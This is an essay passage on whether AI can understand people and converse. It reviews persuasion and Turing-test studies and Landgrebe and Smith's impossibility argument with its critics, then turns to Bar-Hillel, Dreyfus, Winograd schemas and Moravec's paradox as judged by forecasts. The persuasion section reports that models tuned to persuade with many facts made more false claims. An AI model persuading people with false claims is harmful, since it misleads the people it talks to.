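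Many survey answers are easy to guess from what most people think, so accurate predictions don't necessarily show detailed knowledge of each person. A 2025 project led by researchers at Columbia University built "digital twins" of people from their answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but a model given only each person's demographics did just as well. On a typical question, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2. The twins therefore reflected roughly what people are like in general, but captured rather little of how individuals differ.

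Predicting how staff will take a pay freeze requires the first kind of knowledge, while knowing whether to criticise a particular colleague in front of her boss requires the second.

### Persuading and comforting people

The third ability is acting well with people. Persuasion is one of the few parts of this ability that researchers have measured in large experiments. In a 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and co-authors had 900 Americans debate a social or political question online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political party. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was the more persuasive opponent in 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. Without them, it was about as persuasive as people. Human opponents were no more persuasive when they had the same facts.

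The result suggests that GPT-4 was tailoring its arguments to the person. A far larger study, by Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors in late 2025, points to a different explanation. They had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Giving the models personal information about the participants changed their persuasiveness by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade made it more persuasive by a much larger margin, and so did telling it to fill its messages with facts and evidence. The more persuasive versions also made more false claims.

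If persuasion mostly comes from quickly supplying many apparent facts, a model's persuasiveness is weak evidence that it understands the person it is talking to. Acting well also includes knowing when not to press an argument, which neither study rewarded.

Tests of emotional understanding come closer to measuring everyday tact. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and co-authors gave six models five tests that psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence. In one item, a colleague steals Michael's idea and is congratulated for it. The best answer is that Michael should talk to his superior, rather than argue, sulk or steal an idea back. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the tests, which people found about as difficult as the originals. The emotion questions in the later *CogToM* were also among the easiest for models.

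These items describe the situation in words and offer the sensible response as an option. In real life, Michael might only go quiet on a call, and the speech models discussed earlier could not tell a mildly frustrated voice from a neutral one. Many people who know they should talk to their superior still lose their temper, so a person's score on such a test predicts their behaviour imperfectly, and a model's score may predict its behaviour even less well.

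People's reactions also depend on who they think is talking. In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin and co-authors (2025) showed people sympathetic messages written by an AI system. Participants found a message more supportive if they believed it came from a person. So a model may comfort someone less than a friend would even if it chooses exactly the right words, and a better understanding of human psychology wouldn't necessarily change that.

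### The three-party Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test in roughly this form in 2025. Each judge had two five-minute conversations at once, then decided which partner was human. Some of the 284 participants were students, and the rest were recruited online.

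| System | Times the judge chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with a persona | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

Judges who could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person would have chosen it as the human half the time. They chose it 73% of the time, so they were noticing a difference but wrongly taking it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

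The persona was a set of instructions to behave like a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5 played the part very well, but it was Jones and Bergen who had realized that judges would find such a person convincing. Most judges also spent their five minutes on small talk. Earlier in 2025, Sharon Temtsin and co-authors had run a three-party test with no time limit, in which all but one of the participants identified GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is an older model, so the two studies don't show how much of GPT-4.5's success depended on the short conversations.

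Passing this test shows that a system can write like a person for a few minutes, but not that it could foresee what the judge would do the next day or notice that the judge was upset. ELIZA mostly turned people's statements back into questions, and it was still judged human in nearly a quarter of its games. Passing does count against the claim that no machine could hold a casual written conversation without being identified as a machine.

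### Whether psychology is understood well enough to be a standard

It may seem unfair to require machines to master human psychology when psychologists themselves disagree about much of it and some of their best-known findings have not held up. In a 2015 study, researchers repeated 100 published psychology experiments, and 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals.

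Tests of theory of mind may not measure a single ability. In 2019 Katherine Rice Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay gave several of them to the same children and adults and found that the scores were barely related. If theory of mind is a collection of separate skills, the uneven results in *CogToM* would be unsurprising, and "Do language models have theory of mind?" would be a poor question. Keller and Eisenmann add that the ways people express theory of mind vary with culture and neurological differences, so one group's typical answers may not suit another.

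But a standard of human performance doesn't require a theory of how people achieve it. Children learn to predict their parents without reading any psychology, and a language model can learn from descriptions of behaviour without anyone having explained it. Evaluators only have to record what people thought or did and compare a machine's predictions with those of other people. (Whether minds are too complex for any computer to model is a separate argument.)

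People are worse at inferring each other's thoughts than they might expect, so a machine could match them and still be wrong most of the time. The psychologist William Ickes filmed pairs of people talking, then had each person watch the film and report what they had been thinking at particular moments. Strangers guessed their partner's thoughts correctly about 20% of the time, and close friends about 30%.

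The difference between strangers and friends suggests that a fair test would give a model the same history with a person that her colleagues have, then compare its predictions with theirs. For example, someone who saves a criticism of a colleague until after a meeting may know little about psychology in general but have watched her in 50 other meetings. If the model did worse, this might be because it had no lasting memory of her, or because nobody had written down how she looked when the boss walked in.

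## The argument that conversation and minds cannot be modelled by computer

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no amount of data, memory or computing power would let a machine deal with people as we do. LeCun and Zahavy think AI needs a different design, but Landgrebe and Smith think no design could work. Landgrebe is a physician and mathematician who founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, according to *In Our Own Image* (2024), which introduces a set of essays about the book.

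### The premises

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system.
2. No one can model such a system mathematically well enough to reproduce its behaviour on a computer.
3. To build a machine with human-level intelligence, engineers would need such a model.
4. Artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible.

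A system can be complicated without being complex in this sense. A phone is complicated, but engineers can predict what it will do, which makes it what the book calls a logic system. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, also counts the solar system and the Chernobyl power station in normal operation as non-complex. His complex systems include every organism, every family, the New York Stock Exchange, and Chernobyl after the power surge of 26 April 1986.

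The philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the book's seven marks of a complex system in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023). In simplified form, they are:

- Its parts, and even the kinds of part it has, change over time.
- Different kinds of part interact in different ways.
- Several of the basic physical forces act in it together.
- Averages over its possible states don't reveal the path it will take.
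- A supply of energy keeps it from settling down.
- Its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting.
- Small differences at the start can become large ones later (chaos).

Chaos matters more for some forecasts than for others. The planets' orbits are chaotic too, with errors growing about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to only 150 metres in ten million years, but to 150 million kilometres in 100 million years. We call the solar system predictable because nobody needs a forecast that far ahead. So whether a model is good enough depends on the task, which here is holding a conversation.

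### Why they think dialogue is beyond mathematics

Landgrebe and Smith had already applied the argument to dialogue in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They treat the ability to converse as a necessary condition of general intelligence, partly because nearly every use of a generally intelligent machine would involve language. Even a robot that clears rubbish would have to understand a shouted warning. Conversation is a practical requirement for many jobs, but they make it part of the definition of general intelligence.

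In their main example, Mary and Jack are talking. In the seventh round, Mary says something that Jack can interpret only by recalling the third. It also reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about, and he answers with that in mind. His reply makes perfect sense to him but seems to her to come from nowhere. Conversation therefore lacks the Markov property, which many models of processes assume:

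P(uₜ | u₁, …, uₜ₋₁) = P(uₜ | uₜ₋₁)

Here uₜ is the utterance at turn t, and the equation means that its probability depends only on the utterance just before it.

Another of their examples is a pause in conversation. How long it should last depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, what they know about each other, and whether one of them is looking at his phone. A pause may mean that the conversation is over or that the speakers are in a battle of wills. To respond well, they argue, you need a lifetime of experience and an aim of your own, such as making peace.

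They derive three obstacles from such cases. Dialogue doesn't fit any known type of mathematical model. It varies too much for anyone to collect enough training data. And much of what matters is never said, so recordings don't contain it.

The first obstacle is much weaker than it looks, because a language model doesn't assume the Markov property. It estimates the left-hand side of the equation, using as much of the conversation so far as it can take in, so it can connect round seven with round three. Neither the model nor Mary can see Jack's private memory, but she can ask him what made him think of that.

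On data, the pair correctly point out that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. If each turn could go 1,000 ways, four turns would allow a trillion conversations. But Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and they accept that machines have mastered it. A network that generalises well doesn't need to have seen a position before to play it well.

Landgrebe and Smith reply more convincingly that a program can score its own games of Go, but conversation has no comparable score. They concluded that reinforcement learning could not produce convincing dialogue. Developers got round this by using people's ratings as the score. These ratings are a crude measure of a good conversation, but they improved the models a great deal.

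The third obstacle partly remains, because a transcript doesn't record what a silence meant. But people often explain afterwards what they meant, and novels describe silences at length, so text contains more of the unspoken part of conversation than the argument implies.

### Impossible, or impossible with today's mathematics?

Few critics focus on the first premise. Simon notes that researchers still debate how chaotic a healthy brain is. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) grants that the brain is a complex system but asks whether thinking must be a complex system too.

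His main target is the second premise, in which he separates two meanings of "cannot". It could mean that no mathematics we know can model complex systems, or that no such mathematics could exist. The book claims the second and compares it to the halting problem, which shows what a proof of impossibility looks like. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program, whether it would eventually stop. You could then write a program that runs H on its own code, then runs forever if H predicts that it will stop and stops if H predicts that it won't. H would be wrong about that program, so H can't exist.

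Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. It surveys existing methods, argues that they are inadequate, and cites the doubts of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. The book argues that success would require a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, calls the book perhaps the strongest case ever made against general AI, but adds that "never" is a very long time.

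Landgrebe and Smith compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine, which no future technology will deliver. The comparison doesn't hold, because thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion, while no known law rules out a useful model of a brain.

They are right that the practical difficulty is enormous. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) points out that researchers have mapped all the connections between a roundworm's 302 neurons and still can't model its behaviour. Simon is more hopeful about approximations and mentions NASA's recent asteroid missions, but these are a poor example, since the solar system is on Smith's list of non-complex systems. Weather forecasts would be a better example, because they are never exact but are still useful several days ahead.

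### Matching an ability without modelling the organ

The third premise is the weakest, because aircraft designers didn't need a model of a bird to build machines that fly. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport also compares the book's reasoning to arguing that we can't reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough.

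Simon similarly argues that a simulation can produce a storm that behaves as hurricanes do, even though it may be impossible to predict exactly where a particular hurricane will hit land. In the same way, uploading a particular person's mind might require an impossibly accurate model of that person's brain, but general intelligence would require only a system with abilities in the human range.

Saba adds that people can build systems they can't model, such as a program that rewrites itself as it runs. Landgrebe and Smith come close to conceding this. In their UK Column interview, *Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith* (2025), one of them says that training on huge amounts of data creates "algorithms which we do not understand". Engineers evidently didn't need a predictive model of those algorithms to build them.

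Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand a perfect copy of the brain. They say their point is that nobody can model even how a parrot deals with a new situation while looking for food. This answers the charge of perfectionism but not Fredkin's point about feathers. Go programs contain no model of a player's brain, yet they accept these programs as successes of "narrow" AI. They therefore need to explain why general ability, unlike skill at Go, should depend on copying the human brain.

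Their reason is that machines can't respond well to a new kind of situation without training for it, which is how they define intelligence in the UK Column interview. But GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without instructions, and another OpenAI model found exotic spheres that no one had described before. A defender could say that both models had trained on related problems, but so has any person who solves a new problem, and related experience shouldn't disqualify machines if it doesn't disqualify people.

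The interview also includes the claim that every Waymo taxi has its own remote pilot, because the software fails in situations it wasn't set up for. If each taxi had its own pilot, the power cut in San Francisco would not have left taxis waiting for overloaded staff to answer their requests.

### What they predicted about conversation

The table compares claims from the 2019 paper and the book's first edition with the record as of late 2026. The book's claims are those that Rapaport quotes.

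| Claim | Record |
|---|---|
| Most people will quickly sense that they are talking to a machine (2019) | In short written chats, judges usually took GPT-4.5 with a persona for the human |
| Chatbots become less coherent as a conversation goes on (2019) | Leading models stay coherent through long written conversations, though they still make mistakes |
| Nobody could collect enough data to train a network whose replies suit a whole conversation (2022) | Developers trained such networks on text from the internet and people's ratings |
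| Without an adequate model of language, machines will fail at things like puns (2022) | Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the punchlines of television comedy more often than native speakers did |
| Machines can't combine words with tone, gesture and expression (2019) | Speech models failed to notice mild frustration in a voice when the words were neutral |

The claims about written conversation have held up badly. When Landgrebe and Smith wrote the paper, they could point to GPT-2, which answered only 4.1% of the questions on a factual test correctly. By 2023 Rapaport, who doesn't think ChatGPT understands anything, accepted that its replies arguably suited a conversation as a whole. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who is often sceptical about AI, says it can "converse in flawless natural language".

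The 2019 paper also argued that a machine has no life story to draw on, so it would need background information like an undercover agent's cover story. A short persona was enough to give GPT-4.5 this background.

The claim about tone and gesture has held up best. But the explanation for it, that the combinations are too varied to learn, doesn't fit Luo and colleagues' finding that two speech models picked up some information about tone and then made little use of it.

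None of these results meets the full standard that Landgrebe and Smith set in 2019. It requires a spoken conversation of any length with a machine that can see the other person, can take the initiative, and takes no more effort to talk to than a human does. The test is demanding but fair, and a machine could in principle pass it.

### How the second edition deals with language models

The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the same core argument and still has a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language". While preparing the new edition, Smith wrote that nothing in their arguments had changed since ChatGPT.

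In the short paper *ChatGPT*, Smith (2023) calls the system narrow AI because everything it produces depends on a finite body of text collected by a certain date. He compares this to the world of a video game, which the software fixes in advance. As evidence, he reports that ChatGPT answered questions about J. K. Rowling well but treated a Hungarian philosopher named Nyíri as three different people.

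That was a weakness, and models still invent facts. But people also learn from finite experience, so if learning from finite data makes a system narrow, nobody has general intelligence. Many current systems can also search the web and use pages written after their training ended, although their parameters usually stay fixed as they do.

A bigger difficulty is Smith's concession that "language production and interpretation" is, like chess and Go, among the few intellectual tasks at which narrow AI has succeeded. Yet the first edition, as Rapaport quotes it, calls mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The two statements are compatible only if mastering language takes much more than producing and interpreting it.

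Smith seems to think so, since he still classes every conversation as a complex system. The pair have also said that chatbots react to what people type without really taking part in a conversation. If "really taking part" means having intentions and a will, the dispute is no longer about mathematics, and no improvement in what machines say could settle it.

Smith also names tasks at which he believes AI will always fail, including resolving a dispute, questioning witnesses after a traffic accident, interpreting medical scans to diagnose and treat patients, managing a company and commanding a special forces squadron. These predictions are better because people can check them. The prediction about scans already looks doubtful. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found more breast cancers than standard screening and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%,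 though radiologists still made the decisions.

### Whether the argument is reassuring

The book's subtitle is *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland accepts the book's case against general AI, including the example of the pause, but not the reassurance. He thinks machines without general intelligence can still do serious harm, for instance by letting people's skills decay, and suggests changing the title and dropping the subtitle and the last page.

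The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten points out that people often build things they don't understand. If intelligent machines turn out to be complex systems in the book's sense, the book's argument would show only that nobody can guarantee how they will behave, not that nobody can build them. Rapaport remarks that a machine might still rule the world even if it failed to understand a pun.

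## Predicting which abilities machines will acquire late

Like many people before them, Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers will never manage certain things humans do easily. Some of the earlier claims are old enough to check. A few researchers have also proposed general rules for which abilities will come late. If those rules work, they should help predict whether conversation, sight and an understanding of human psychology will be among them.

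### "The box was in the pen"

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel began working on machine translation in 1951 and came to think that its main goal could not be achieved. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) uses the example "The box was in the pen," from a story about a small boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and any competent reader picks the enclosure. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

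Readers choose correctly because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. In 1949 Warren Weaver, whose memorandum helped to launch research on machine translation, suggested that a computer could work out a word's meaning from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that those words help only a reader who already knows about pens and boxes. When colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine that knowledge, he answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He added that what people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, without having memorised any of this.

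Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but he seems to have assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down in an encyclopedia. *The Universal Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991), mentions one such attempt, Cyc, whose staff expected to need over 100 million logical sentences about everyday objects and actions. Language models instead picked up such knowledge by training on text. They use the surrounding words to work out what "pen" means, much as Weaver had proposed.

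Bar-Hillel set no formal test, but by 2023 general-purpose models routinely handled sentences like his. Those models still fell short of general intelligence. GPT-4, for example, scored 27% on a scale that Hendrycks and colleagues later devised to measure it.

### Dreyfus on context and the body

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries expecting to produce gold as well. He sorted intelligent activities into four kinds and judged how likely digital computers were to succeed at each. The table's last column shows what happened later.

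| Kind of activity | Examples | Prospects, according to Dreyfus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Good | Mechanical dictionary by 1954 |
| Simple formal | Draughts, noughts and crosses | Good | Program better than the draughts champion from 1994 |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go | Slight | Chess champion beaten in 1997, a leading Go player in 2016 |
| Non-formal | Translating natural language, recognising varied patterns | None | Object recognition from about 2012, fluent translation and conversation by 2023 |

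He had good reasons for doubt. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, a chess program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

Dreyfus argued that chess programs faced a problem of principle. To judge whether a piece is in danger, a program has to consider who is ahead, who is attacking and whether a capture would allow a forced mate. Some of those judgements depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A program must therefore either cut the analysis short and play crudely, or repeat it endlessly. A human player defines danger only as precisely as the next move requires. Dreyfus called this ability ambiguity tolerance and thought digital computers lacked it by definition.

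Chess programs won even though they cut their analysis short. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Programs that relied on explicit rules and fast search made little progress with language. Dreyfus said that machines which handled everyday language would have to be non-digital, but the neural networks that now handle it run on ordinary digital computers. A defender of Dreyfus can still say that he was right about programs built on rules and search, and that neural networks work differently. He also quoted Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a fair description of a neural network.

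In his later book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus devoted chapters to the role of the body, the situation and human needs in intelligent behaviour. His argument that these matter has held up better for kitchen work than for conversation. A system with no body or needs can now usually tell which facts matter to a written question, a kind of judgement Dreyfus thought depended on having both.

### AI-complete problems

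By the late 1980s, AI researchers were using the term "AI-complete" for problems that seemed to require solving everything else first. Fanya Montalvo coined it by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the mathematics of computing. *AI-complete*, an entry in a long-running glossary of programmers' slang called the Jargon File, applies the term to any problem whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence. Its examples are seeing and using language as well as a person does. According to the entry, every attempt at either problem as of 2003 had been held back by the amount of context and intelligence it seemed to require.

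The analogy promises more than it delivers. Mathematicians call a problem B NP-complete if its answers are easy to check and they can convert every problem A with easily checked answers into B. The conversion is a quick procedure f that turns any question x about A into a question f(x) about B with the same answer:

x is a "yes" case of A if and only if f(x) is a "yes" case of B.

A problem is complete for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently converted into it, so a fast method for that problem would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found such a conversion for AI problems. To show that language is AI-complete, you would have to convert even physical tasks, such as cracking an egg, into language problems. A robot could describe each camera image in words and follow the spoken advice it got back, but the description would leave out most of the information it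 needs to control its fingers, and the advice would come too late.

The record supports a weaker claim, that progress in language comes with progress in some other abilities but not all. Models that became good at written language also became good at mathematics and programming, so Agüera y Arcas had some reason to call language AI-complete, but they did not become good at household work. AI-completeness can still be defended on the grounds that no machine has fully mastered language, since speech models miss mild annoyance and agents don't ask about ambiguous requests. Even if correct, that defense makes the idea useless for forecasting, because we could confirm that a machine had solved an AI-complete problem only once general intelligence already existed.

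### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque proposed a more precise test in 2010 and published a fuller version with two colleagues in 2012. It builds on an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. A program gets one sentence from each such pair, chosen at random, and has to say what the pronoun refers to. A program that relies on clues shared by both sentences does no better than guessing, which scores 50%, while people score about 95%.

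In the best-known Winograd schema, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. Resolving the pronoun takes the same knowledge of sizes as understanding Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen", so recording when machines can do it comes close to testing his claim.

In a 2016 contest on similar pronoun problems, the best of six systems scored 58%. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than chance on the original collection scored 57.1% in 2018. A system had reached 72.5% by May 2019, and one reached 90.1% that November.

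*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes several people's predictions about the challenge. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who created most of the schemas, that clever engineers would find tricks for this one kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

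Davis and his co-authors now accept that solving the schemas is not the same as having common sense, let alone intelligence. Of the 273 sentences in the standard set, 37 can be solved by simple word association. For example, a program can work out whether "it" means the roof or the fallen tree without picturing the storm, because people repair roofs and remove fallen trees. When Yanai Elazar and co-authors corrected for flaws in the data and scoring, models scored significantly lower.

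The system that scored 90.1% could not hold a conversation, so passing the test did not demonstrate general intelligence. But Hofstadter expected narrow tricks, and the method that succeeded was the most general anyone had tried. Researchers trained a large network to fill in missing words across a vast amount of text, then adapted it to the task with examples. Within four years, closely related methods had produced models that could translate, write programs and chat. The score was a better indication of the method's promise than of the system's own abilities.

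### Moravec's paradox

The people who proposed these barriers mostly reasoned from a single example, but Moravec had a theory. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that making them see and move as well as a one-year-old was hard and perhaps impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

In the early 1970s, programs that proved theorems did about as well as first-year university students, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, as Moravec noted, two desk-sized computers could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was complicated and unreliable.

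His explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and natural selection organised large parts of the brain to do both very well. We think of seeing as easy because everyone can do it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we do it badly, but until recently we had no competitor to compare ourselves with.

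In 1998 Moravec described human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power was slowly flooding. He placed arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about half a century.

Even Moravec underestimated how hard physical skills would be. In 1991 he forecast that general-purpose robots would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients between 2000 and 2010. He expected robots that learn from reward by 2020, and robots that rehearse a task in an internal simulation by 2030. Researchers have built both of these kinds roughly on schedule, but no robot on sale in 2010 could cook beef Stroganoff, his example of a gourmet meal, in an ordinary kitchen. He expected robots that reason to come last, in the 2030s, although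 he thought reasoning programs without bodies would become superhuman before then.

### Erdil's version of the argument

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, tries to turn the paradox into a forecasting method. Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, starts with how much a brain could inherit. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, or synapses. If each needs one byte, storing them takes 100 terabytes. He puts the genome's three billion base pairs at about 400 megabytes. That figure is too low. Each base pair is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits:

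3 billion base pairs × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 750 megabytes

The figure of "a few billion bits" in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* agrees with this. The mistake doesn't affect Erdil's conclusion, because the connections would still take up about 130,000 times as much space as the genome. He infers that genes specify the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and that the brain has to learn the rest.

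A genome could still supply a good deal of skill, since a short rule can produce an orderly pattern of many connections. Foals walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time for learning. If people also inherit part of their ability to see and move, this strengthens Erdil's case, because a machine would have to learn that part from scratch.

He next estimates how much computation a person's learning takes. If each synapse fires between one and 100 times a second and each firing counts as roughly one operation, then:

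10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

The leading models passed 10²⁴ operations of training in about 2023. Erdil also thinks they use much more data than people do, which is certainly true of words, though LeCun's count of bytes would make the totals about equal. If machines have enough computation and data but still do worse at something, the brain must have a better algorithm for it. So the abilities that machines acquire late should be those for which evolution found especially good algorithms. Erdil expects an ability to be in this group if it meets two conditions:

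- It is old, because natural selection is slow.
- Doing it better made a large difference to survival and reproduction.

Machines should acquire an ability late if it evolved long ago and was under strong pressure to improve. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Reasoning evolved too recently. Basic communication is old, but Erdil thinks it came under little pressure to improve before human culture took off, because communicating well is of little use if everyone around you does it badly. Training data also matters, since machines should acquire an ability sooner if they can train on far more examples of it than a person meets in a lifetime.

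Finally, Erdil suggests that heavily optimised abilities can be identified by how little people differ in them. One mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's. The larger the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the sooner he expects automation. He offers this as one signal among several, and it has two weaknesses. First, a large gap in output can come from a small gap in ability, since a slightly better mathematician may prove a theorem first and get all the credit. Second, nearly every adult passes a simple false-belief test, so by this rule it should have been one of the last things machines learned to do.

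*35 Thoughts About AGI* draws a different lesson from the same theory. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's cars have logged millions. Evolution may have optimised learning itself, in which case machines would lag at any job that has to be learned quickly, manual or not. The essay cited models' trouble with the ARC puzzles as a sign of this. GPT-6 Astra has since learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than most people need, so the lag is at least smaller than it looked in 2025.

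### How Erdil's forecasts have fared

Erdil made his forecasts in December 2024, and two years is long enough for a first check.

| Forecast | Record in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early: mathematics and the abstract parts of research | Correct for mathematics, largely correct for research |
| Early: software engineering | Correct for much of the work |
| Early: novels, music and digital art | Correct for short pieces, unclear for novels |
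| Early: parts of senior management | Too vague to score |
| Late: car repair, plumbing, surgery | Correct so far |

AI has settled several famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping to develop them. Jarred Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that one engineer supervising Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people for the streaming service Deezer, 97% failed to tell AI-generated songs from human ones. But robots still fail at most household tasks.

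This is a good record, but some of the forecasts were easy. By late 2024 models already wrote code, solved competition problems and made pictures, so extending the trend would have produced much the same forecasts. Correct forecasts support the evolutionary argument only where extending the trend would have given a different answer.

In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and co-authors concluded that tasks requiring scientific skills would be relatively resistant to language models. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argued that such tasks should be automated early, because people never evolved an efficient algorithm for science. Events have supported Erdil's view. He also lists forecasts that failed because they assumed future AI would resemble the AI of the day. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules. Andrew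 Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics or question answering.

Ease of checking would explain the successes about as well. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can automatically reward a model for millions of correct attempts. Erdil accepts that this helps. Mathematics and software are easy to check as well as recent in evolutionary terms, so machines' early success at them can't show which property mattered.

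Driving separates them a little better. It relies on old skills, such as judging distance and movement, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities before AI did any important original mathematics. The taxis don't need hands, though, and their developers gave them laser scanners and an enormous amount of practice. So an old skill can arrive early if the machine has better sensors than we do and the job doesn't involve the hardest part.

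### Narayanan's objections

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the paradox is neither true nor useful. He points out that nobody has tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI. The result would depend on the choice of tasks, and Narayanan thinks AI researchers choose them in a way that guarantees the paradox.

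| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Noughts and crosses, judging how bright a picture is | Playing football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers find football interesting because they know it is possible, and web search interesting because it is useful. They ignore noughts and crosses because it is trivial, and share prices because nobody makes progress. A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 100 tasks in each of the four cells. The correlation between "easy for people" and "easy for AI" is then zero. If researchers overlook 90 of the 100 tasks in each uninteresting cell, it becomes

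(10 × 10 − 100 × 100) ÷ (110 × 110) = −0.82,

a strong paradox produced entirely by selection.

This is a good objection to the slogan that what is easy for people is hard for AI, but it matters less to the question of which abilities will hold back general intelligence. Predicting share prices and reading undeciphered scripts don't belong in that comparison, because people can't do them either. Noughts and crosses does belong, but Moravec's theory never implied that it would be hard for machines, because people didn't evolve to play it. Judging the brightness of a picture is a better counterexample, because animals have responded to light for hundreds of millions of years, yet a cheap sensor can measure it.

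Narayanan's historical objection is that vision was the standard example of a hard problem for AI until performance improved sharply in about 2012. In that year's main contest for recognising objects in photographs, a neural network got 15% of the pictures wrong, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Most of the ideas behind it dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book. The main new element was the use of graphics processors, which can do the necessary arithmetic quickly. Narayanan concludes that robotics could have a breakthrough just as suddenly, so its difficulty is no reason to feel safe.

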